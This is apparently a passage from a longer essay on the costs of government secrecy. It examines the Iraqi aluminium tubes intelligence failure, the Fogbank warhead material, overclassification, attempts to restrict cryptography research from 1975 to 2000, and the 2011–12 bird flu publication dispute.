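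DeVolpi and colleagues think secrecy did the most harm in 1949, when the United States decided in private whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, including Fermi, opposed it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The government didn't declassify their report until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that an open debate might have delayed the weapon and allowed an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban it, and that secrecy gained nothing, since Soviet scientists knew that fusion powers the stars. The claim about a delay and a ban is speculative, because Soviet work was already under way and Stalin might not have kept an agreement. But the advisers' objections were mostly moral and strategic, and the government could have published those without revealing how to build the weapon.

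Even a formal review does not always protect an author. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, wrote an article in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons and submitted it to the laboratory's classification staff, who found nothing secret in it. After a journal published it in 2013, other officials decided it did contain classified information. The laboratory dismissed him the following year, though it cited budget cuts.

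## The Iraqi aluminium tubes and other costs of secrecy inside government

Secrecy can also keep experts apart even when they all hold security clearances. In 2001 American agencies began arguing about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, and the side with the weaker technical case won. Two inquiries later examined the classified record. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. A commission on weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission), appointed by George W. Bush and led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, published its *Case Study* of Iraq in 2005.

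### Rockets or centrifuges

Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991. International inspectors dismantled what they found and left the country in 1998. Early in 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. The New York Times reported that the tubes were to come from Hong Kong. United Nations resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, because they can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The tubes can also form the bodies of small artillery rockets.

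In April 2001 the CIA, relying largely on one centrifuge analyst, told senior officials that the tubes had little use except in enrichment. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge specialists, disagreed the next day and thought the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons. By August its analysts had found that the newly ordered tubes had the same alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness as a stock Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, which was for an 81-millimetre rocket.

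The Energy Department's specialists thought the tubes were poorly suited to a centrifuge. The walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors, and the diameter was about half that of the machine Iraq had tested in 1990. The CIA answered that the tubes resembled two centrifuge designs from decades earlier. When Energy analysts asked which of the two Iraq was supposedly following, the CIA's analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky". The Senate Intelligence Committee found the CIA's comparison misleading. The CIA's chart left out Iraq's own rocket tubes and gave the wrong wall thickness for one of the centrifuge designs, as that design's inventor confirmed to the Energy Department.

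The CIA also considered the alloy too expensive for rockets. Pentagon rocket engineers told the committee that it was a standard, cheap choice, and American, Russian and Swiss rockets use it. But the National Ground Intelligence Center, the army's experts on conventional weapons, supported the CIA and judged the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the rocket Iraq already had.

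The CIA's best argument was that Iraq wanted its tubes made to tighter tolerances (the small variations in size that a buyer will accept) than most rockets require. The Energy Department replied that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign design often ask for more precision than they need, and that the tolerances were still looser than a centrifuge maker would want. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) returned to Iraq in late 2002 and interviewed an engineer on the rocket programme. He said that his ministry had told him to improve the rocket without redesigning it, and that tightening the tolerances was the only change he could make. The inspectors matched his requests to the purchase orders.

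After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, and concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. It also found some details that this did not fully explain. For example, shortly before the war Iraq had accepted less precise home-made tubes for the same rocket.

### What the public version left out

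In September 2002 several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by all the intelligence agencies. Officials wrote it in about three weeks. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a private research group, each of roughly ten agencies had one vote, and the CIA won a majority. The vote of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, therefore counted as much as that of the department that develops American centrifuges.

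The classified estimate did record the dissent. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau each set out their view of the tubes at length in separate boxes. But the Energy Department weakened its case by agreeing, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. That evidence included reports of uranium purchases in Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the overall conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. An Energy analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding.

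In October the government published an unclassified white paper based on the estimate. It said that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" thought they were for conventional weapons, but it did not disclose that "some" included the government's own centrifuge experts. It also omitted the estimate's admission that there was "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons, and the air force's dissent about the purpose of Iraqi drones.

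Officials told the committee that they had withheld the names of the dissenting agencies for security reasons. If Iraq learned that American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that explanation as a cover story. This is a reasonable worry in general, but Iraq already had the explanation, having declared the rockets to inspectors six years earlier. The White House released the agencies' dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

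### How far secrecy was to blame

Restrictions on access kept specialists from checking one another's work. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read or challenge them. George Tenet, the CIA's director, testified that he did not learn of the dispute until September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

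In January 2003 CIA analysts asked the Pentagon's rocket engineers about the tubes. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told the committee that he had withheld the wall thickness because the engineers' clearances were too low, but the engineers remembered receiving the figure. They said the tubes would make perfectly usable rockets, and one suggested asking the Italian government about a similar rocket, which was the one Iraq had copied.

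Other failures to share had little to do with classification rules. The CIA hired contractors to spin the tubes at high speed and did not involve the Energy Department, whose staff held the necessary clearances. The CIA first reported five tests, including a successful one that lasted two hours. The corrected report listed 31 tests and gave the length of the successful one as 65 minutes. When asked why he had not consulted the department, the CIA's analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". Another group of contractors reviewed the whole question in one day, using only material the CIA had given them.

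Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes the Energy Department's analysts as "effectively shut out of the process". This is fair for the tests and the restricted papers, but less so for the estimate, where anyone with access could read their argument. Few people in Congress seem to have done so. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the estimate's summary, though even the summary mentioned the dissent.

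Both inquiries put most of the blame on the analysts' assumptions, which no change in the secrecy rules would have corrected. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's programme before 1991, so they expected Iraq to be hiding another one. They treated Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and took evidence supporting it as evidence of deception. In early September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket, but the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

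Political pressure is the other rival explanation. Both inquiries reported no evidence that it had changed the analysts' judgements. But they relied heavily on asking the analysts, who had reasons to deny it, and the committee left officials' public use of the intelligence for a later report. Three Democrats on the committee added a statement that its report had not fully explained the pressure on the agencies. The Energy analyst's remark suggests that some people adjusted their position without anyone telling them to.

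Until September 2002 the purchase itself was secret, so outside experts could contest very little. Then officials told the *New York Times* about the tubes, which the paper reported as evidence of a nuclear programme. David Albright, a physicist who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, soon questioned publicly whether the tubes were specifically meant for centrifuges. He didn't have the Energy Department's papers, and the specialists who wrote them could not lawfully discuss them with him. On 13 September the *Times* quoted an official claiming that the best experts at laboratories such as Oak Ridge, a centre of centrifuge research, supported the CIA. Energy officials later told the committee that the vast majority of those experts disagreed. Secrecy law made it risky for them to say so at the time, so officials who favoured the CIA's view could give reporters a misleading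 account with little fear of contradiction.

Outsiders had much better evidence by early 2003. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the Security Council in March that his inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that American officials had played down the agencies' dissents. The CIA rejected the IAEA's findings, again mostly in papers written only for senior officials. The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report. In July 2004 the Carnegie Endowment's *Statement on Intelligence Report* called the intelligence failure "evident from open sources for many months". By then search teams had been in Iraq for more than a year.

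Secrecy helped the mistake persist, though it probably did not cause it. A competent rocket engineer could have refuted the claim that the tubes were wrong for rockets from their dimensions alone, and more than a dozen countries had such engineers. If the government had published the dimensions in 2001, someone would probably have recognised them. It is much less certain that this would have prevented the war, since the tubes were only one part of the case for it.

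### Fogbank

Secrecy may also make it harder for a government to retain knowledge. Fogbank is a material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines, and the government keeps its composition and purpose secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads, but it had not made any in quantity since the 1980s and by 2000 no longer knew how.

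*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what followed. The weapons agency had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and the factory was gone except for a small pilot plant. Managers recognised the danger and sensibly planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant, and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. The agency also moved money away from the pilot plant and did not seriously pursue a substitute until 2007, after batches of Fogbank had failed.

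The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost came to $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant waiting.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argued that the episode showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis (2009) also thought the agency had managed production badly. They are right about the delay, which matched the late opening of the factory almost exactly. But GAO also found that the agency had lost the knowledge, and better management would only have given it more time to relearn it.

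GAO did not name secrecy as a cause. Secrecy could still have contributed, since no outside company made Fogbank, no university studied it, and there was no published literature to consult when the specialists had gone. But secret records can be complete, and these were not. An article in Los Alamos's weapons journal later in 2009 suggested a further problem. The original process had depended on an impurity in a raw material, which modern purification removed, and the workers of the 1980s had not known that it mattered. They could not have written it down. Poor records, retirements and bad luck explain most of the case, and secrecy at most removed a possible backup. (GAO's public report summarises a classified one, so outsiders cannot rule out that the full version gives secrecy a larger part.)

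### How much is classified without need?

About 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. ISOO, the office that oversees classification, estimated that the system cost about $18 billion in fiscal year 2017. Both figures are old, and neither measures waste. Much of the money pays for necessities, such as secure computers, that the government would need even if it classified far less.

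Officials have often guessed at how much the government classifies unnecessarily. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, thought only about a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of September 2001, said the same year that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

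These people knew the system well and had little reason to exaggerate its faults while they worked in it. But none of them drew a random sample, and they saw different material. Kean mostly read about events that were already over and widely reported. They also meant different things by overclassification. A document may be secret when it should be public, Top Secret when Secret would do, or secret for ten years too long. At Haave's hearing William Leonard, then ISOO's director, also put the figure above half, but he included information that met the legal test for classification but that he thought the government would do better to share. The marking errors that ISOO's inspectors found in 2024 don't establish the true figure either, since many were only paperwork faults.

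Rulings by the government's declassification appeals panel are better evidence, because its members read the documents. The panel has released at least part of the disputed text in well over half of the documents it has decided. But this share would be too high as an estimate for the whole system, because people appeal the refusals they think they can overturn and many of the documents are decades old.

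The incentives to overclassify are clearer than the figures on how often it happens. An official who fails to mark a real secret may lose a clearance and with it a career, while one who marks a harmless memo Secret will almost certainly face no consequences. Copying a marking from an earlier document takes seconds, but leaving it off requires a judgement that somebody may question later. Classification can also keep an embarrassing document away from reporters, or a rival office away from a project. The rules allow penalties for needless classification, but agencies hardly ever impose them. In 2011 Leonard, by then retired, filed a complaint that the National Security Agency had classified an obviously harmless document, which prosecutors had used in a case against a former employee. ISOO decided that nobody should be punished.

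Defenders of the system reply that the public sees its failures but not its successes, because an official who believes that a secret has saved lives usually cannot prove it without giving the secret away. Britain concealed for almost thirty years after the Second World War that its codebreakers had read German messages, and only then could the public see how much had depended on Germany not finding out. The harm is easier to see when a secret gets out. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the names of Soviet agents to Moscow in 1985, and at least ten of them were executed. These cases are a good argument for protecting sources and codes, but a much weaker one for the millions of routine markings. Officials can also make the same argument for a secret that protects only a mistake.

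### Attempts at reform

Congress created a commission on government secrecy in 1994 under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. In its 1997 report, the commission argued that secrecy is a form of regulation, one that limits what citizens may know rather than what they may do. Citizens can read ordinary regulations and complain about them, but they cannot see how much is kept secret, so the usual pressure against excess is missing. Moynihan added that agencies treat secrets as property to trade with one another. His main example was Venona, the army's project to decode Soviet messages, which identified Soviet spies in the 1940s. He believed the army had kept it from President Truman, though historians disagree about how much Truman knew.

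The commission wanted a law to set the principles of classification, instead of leaving them to each president's order. Under it, officials would consider the public benefit of disclosure and the cost of protection as well as the possible damage. The commission also expected people to take secrets more seriously if there were fewer of them. Congress did not pass such a law. In 2000 it set up the Public Interest Declassification Board, which can only advise, and in late 2023 adopted some narrower measures on training and technology.

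Recent efforts have mostly released selected records without changing the rules. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the release of files on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King. The first large batch, in March, exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many of them still alive. In April Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, set up a group whose tasks included declassification. Such releases can inform the public, but an administration that picks the documents can leave out those that contradict it, as the 2002 white paper left out the air force's dissent.

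In August 2026 ISOO turned to reforming the slow appeals panel. A faster panel would help people who already know which document they want, but it would do little for specialists like the army's rocket analysts, who did not know that another agency had already answered their question.

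## Cryptography from 1975 to 2000: attempts to restrict published mathematics

Until the 1970s, most American experts on codes worked for the government, many of them at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Then university researchers began to publish work on codes. They had no clearances and had seen no classified information, and no law like the Atomic Energy Act made their ideas secret from the start. Officials who wanted to restrain them had to use laws written for other purposes or ask them to cooperate.

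### Why the NSA was alarmed

In a traditional code, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which they must exchange safely before they can communicate. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around this problem, called public-key encryption. Each person has two linked keys, and publishes one while keeping the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, known as RSA. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody then knew a fast way to recover the primes from the product. *Scientific American* described the method in August 1977, and 7,000 readers wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*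 (2014).

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), an appendix to the Corson report, says the NSA worried that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or learn from academic papers that their existing codes were weak. The agency also worried that publication might expose weaknesses in American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Some equipment in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing machines to last until 2030.

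Hellman thought secrecy was dangerous too. Banks and companies were starting to move money and records between computers, and without good public research they would have poor protection against theft and surveillance. He had asked NSA staff which subjects he should avoid so that he could stay out of the agency's way, but they would not tell him. The refusal made some sense, because a list of sensitive topics would have shown outsiders where to look, but it left him no way to cooperate.

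### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was planning a symposium at Cornell University that October. Meyer warned that articles on cryptography might break the arms export rules, which listed encryption among munitions, and that the IEEE and its authors could face prosecution. Under his interpretation, mailing a journal overseas or giving a talk to foreigners could be an arms export. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that month, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

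Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that neither the classification system nor the Atomic Energy Act covered Hellman's work. The arms export law might cover it if a court read the law broadly, but he doubted that reading would survive a First Amendment challenge. Hellman remembers Schwartz telling him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

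Two of the papers belonged to Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. They wanted to present their own work, but after talking to their families they let Hellman give the talks while they stood on the stage. Hellman later explained that a court case could last years and badly damage the career of someone with a new doctorate, while he already had tenure. Szilard had noticed the same difference in 1940, when he asked a graduate student to hold back a thesis. The government prosecuted nobody, and the letter drew far more attention to the papers than they would otherwise have had.

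### The orders against Davida and Nicolai

In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the principles of his device to anyone except federal agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason or end date and did not say how to appeal.

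Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell to the public. Reason's *Data Privacy* says they had to request a permit even to explain the invention to someone helping them fight the order. The Patent Office told them the army was responsible. Government files later showed that the army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA had wanted the order.

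Both cases reached the press and caused an outcry. The government withdrew the secrecy order on Davida in June 1978 and the one on Nicolai's group in October, a month after *Science* reported the group's story. It imposed no such orders on the more important inventions, the public-key methods that Stanford and MIT had applied to patent in late 1977, and both universities eventually received their patents. Those methods were already in print, so a secrecy order would have protected very little.

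### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

The orders rested on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made wartime powers over patents permanent. To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, and the Patent Office normally publishes the description. The Act lets the government interrupt this process, even when a private person made the invention with private money.

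*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how patent applications are made secret. Patent Office staff compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the relevant defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The current list is classified, but a 1971 version, the latest that outsiders can read properly, includes inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons.

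The order delays the patent and restricts what the inventor and anyone else who knows about the invention may disclose. The mildest kind limits exports but allows disclosure for ordinary business, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, while the strictest requires secure storage and forbids all disclosure. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent, be fined and go to prison.

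The inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though it is hard to argue against a decision without knowing the reason for it. An inventor can also claim compensation, but must then prove the value of a product that may never have reached the market, as the patent attorney Hansen (2026) points out in *Your patent sucks*. In 2015 the government settled one such case by paying $63,000 to Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles.

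The government had 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the Patent Office's figures. Hansen gives 6,543 for the following year. Most cover inventions by the government or its contractors. The figures do not show how many of the orders in force cover private inventors, only how many new ones they receive:

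| Fiscal year | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 21 |
| 2021 | 29 |
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 25 |
| 2024 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 |

The Federation of American Scientists calls these private orders constitutionally suspect because they are prior restraints on people who never agreed to keep a secret. Few inventors have challenged the orders in court, so their constitutionality remains largely untested. The Act covers only people who apply for patents. A researcher who publishes instead is never screened, and an order cannot recall a published paper. In January 1987, at the army's request, the Patent Office imposed an order on a method of proving identity that Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had already described at conferences. The government soon withdrew the order.

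### Voluntary review

Inman first considered asking Congress for new powers. His lawyers drafted a bill, modelled loosely on the Atomic Energy Act, to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years. The bill had no chance because Congress favoured fewer Pentagon controls on trade. Hellman also pointed out that researchers could give a hundred talks about a result before submitting a paper.

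The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, that publishing the likely results of research proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. It suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman refused, fearing that his work would be classified. The foundation funded both, but Adleman's award required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

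That year the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They had not sought or received security clearances, so they had to accept largely on trust that the danger was real.

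In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but was free to ignore the committee's advice. Davida alone voted against the plan. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from work on real codes, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

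By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The scheme placed a light burden on researchers, but this record is weak evidence that it protected anything important. Wallerstein did not describe the two papers, and a researcher with a dangerous result could have declined to submit it. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, especially since journals and the agency reviewed manuscripts at the same time.

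The field was also unusually easy to review. It had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the mathematics as well as any of the authors did. (The agency again relied on a request in 2026, when it asked for a pause in AI code-breaking research.)

The scheme lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", as Inman put it, because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. It failed in one case in 1989. The NSA had asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its employee Merkle, but John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained a copy that had been circulating among reviewers and posted it on the internet.

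### What government cryptographers could not say

James Ellis, an engineer at the British eavesdropping agency GCHQ, thought of public-key encryption before Diffie and Hellman did. He worked out in 1969 and 1970 that it should be possible, but he did not have the mathematics to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a method essentially the same as RSA. The following year his colleague Malcolm Williamson found the method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. GCHQ revealed this only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Inman has claimed that the NSA had the idea even earlier, but he offered no evidence, according to the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*.

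Secrecy denied the three men credit for more than twenty years, but it did not keep the idea from the public for long, because people with no access to GCHQ's papers had rediscovered all of it by 1977. GCHQ made little use of the discovery at the time, partly because computers were too slow. Ellis and his colleagues seem to have missed one of its most valuable uses, the digital signature, which lets a reader check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. Diffie and Hellman described signatures in their first paper. A larger group of readers might have noticed this use sooner, and could also have tested whether Cocks's method was safe.

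The other secret concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. Banks soon used it too. The NSA had helped with the design, and Hellman and other academics suspected it of deliberately weakening the cipher. They were right about the key length. The NSA wanted 48 bits and IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so the eight bits IBM gave up made a search of every key 256 times faster.

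Critics also suspected the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble small blocks of data, because IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen them. The explanation emerged after 1990, when Shamir and another Israeli, Eli Biham, published a technique called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If the cipher is weak, some differences between the results appear more often than chance would produce, and the pattern reveals information about the key. Biham and Shamir used the technique to break several ciphers quickly, but DES resisted it surprisingly well.

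In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, explained that IBM's team had known about the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet at the NSA's request, because explaining the tables would have revealed a powerful way to attack other countries' ciphers.

The silence probably helped the NSA, since foreign designers kept making ciphers with a weakness they did not know about. But designers of commercial ciphers did the same. One such cipher was FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company introduced in the 1980s and which failed badly against the new attack. Secrecy also distorted the argument over DES. For almost twenty years academics suspected sabotage in the part of the cipher that IBM had strengthened, and the people who knew better were not free to correct them.

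### Code as speech

By the 1990s the argument had moved from papers to software. Companies generally needed a licence to export strong encryption, so many sold a weaker version abroad with 40-bit keys. An attacker could try every 40-bit key about 65,000 times faster than every 56-bit key. The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing printed encryption programs, but not a floppy disk with the same programs.

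Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper about it. The State Department told him in the early 1990s that he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech protected by the First Amendment. She then held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's controls but still required a licence, and she ruled against the new rules too.

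A federal appeals court agreed with her in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and objected that officials could refuse a licence with few limits on their discretion and no court review. It did not decide whether the machine-readable version of a program is also protected. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, although some accounts treat it as one.

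Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In 1998 a district judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code mostly does a job, like equipment, and only occasionally expresses an idea. A different appeals court reversed this in April 2000. It held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though it also controls a computer. But the judges left the export rules in place, returned the case to the lower court to consider the latest version of them, and accepted that national security could justify some limits on code.

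The Clinton administration had already dropped most of the controls in January 2000. Companies could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single government review, and anyone could post free source code online after notifying officials. Both the lawsuits and years of pressure from software companies that were losing foreign customers contributed to this change.

### Did the controls fail, or buy time?

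The attempts to restrict academic papers achieved very little. All the central results came out, usually within months, and the letter and secrecy orders mainly made researchers distrust the NSA.

The export controls are harder to judge. People abroad could get strong encryption if they looked for it. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. American companies made much of that software, so the controls probably kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products abroad for several years. That would have helped the NSA even if the controls never stopped a determined government or criminal from getting strong encryption.

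Inman's recollections partly support both views. He told Stanford Magazine that foreigners had encrypted less of their traffic than he had feared, so the damage to national security was smaller. But he attributed this to a lack of demand, which would mean that the controls had little to do with it. The controls may also have reduced demand by making encryption less convenient. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell how much useful information the agencies gained from the delay.

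A National Research Council committee produced the best-informed review of the controls in 1996. It recommended loosening them and concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had clearances and received secret briefings, and it reported that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified material. Inman later changed his mind. After hackers stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter, he said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could get good encryption to companies.

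The weak versions also outlasted the policy. Many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could make them use it and then read the traffic.

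## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012: a dangerous result with no route to secrecy

In 2011 two university laboratories produced a bird flu result that many officials thought too dangerous to publish in full. The American government had paid for the work, but nobody raised the question of publication until the experiments were over. Officials then found no legal way to withhold the details from the public while sharing them with scientists and health ministries that could use them.

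### Two laboratories and an advisory board

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people, mostly those who handle poultry. By the end of 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, and about 60% of those patients had died. The true death rate was probably lower, since doctors miss mild infections. The virus rarely passed between people, and flu researchers disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so easily.

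Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each tried to find out whether bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, funded both projects. Both researchers made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

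The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both manuscripts. The board is a committee of outside experts that gives non-binding advice on dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for good or harm. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let a reader repeat the work. The members feared that someone could use the data to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. In a January article, they described their advice as unanimous.

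That month Fouchier, Kawaoka and about three dozen colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the WHO brought together a small group in Geneva, mostly flu specialists, who favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

### The board changes its advice

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points.

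NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild suggested the data could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain. The majority also worried that countries where the virus was circulating would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information.

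The minority disagreed. They thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain, and that the paper contained enough detail for a reader to misuse the work soon. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently and attention to the laboratory's changes could distract from more important ones. They thought surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

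It's odd that 18 experts with the same manuscript could not agree on such a basic fact, and the early publicity had not helped. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that the revised paper made clear the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. Sam Weiss Evans, a scholar of science policy, argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World* that the board was reassured because the researchers communicated more, not less. This seems right about the majority, but the fuller account did not persuade a third of the board, and the board as a whole still thought the papers raised dual-use concerns.

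Outsiders cannot fully check the decision because the board met in closed session, saw unpublished data on the spread of the virus and received a classified security briefing. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the choice of speakers had favoured publication, which NIH denied. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota centre whose news service covered the affair closely. The government accepted the board's new advice in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

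### Why partial publication failed

Under the December plan, the journals would print shortened papers, and scientists with a good reason would receive the missing details privately. *Science* said it would cooperate only if the government produced a clear plan for sharing those details. The government never did, so the choice was between publishing everything and withholding the details from people who might need them.

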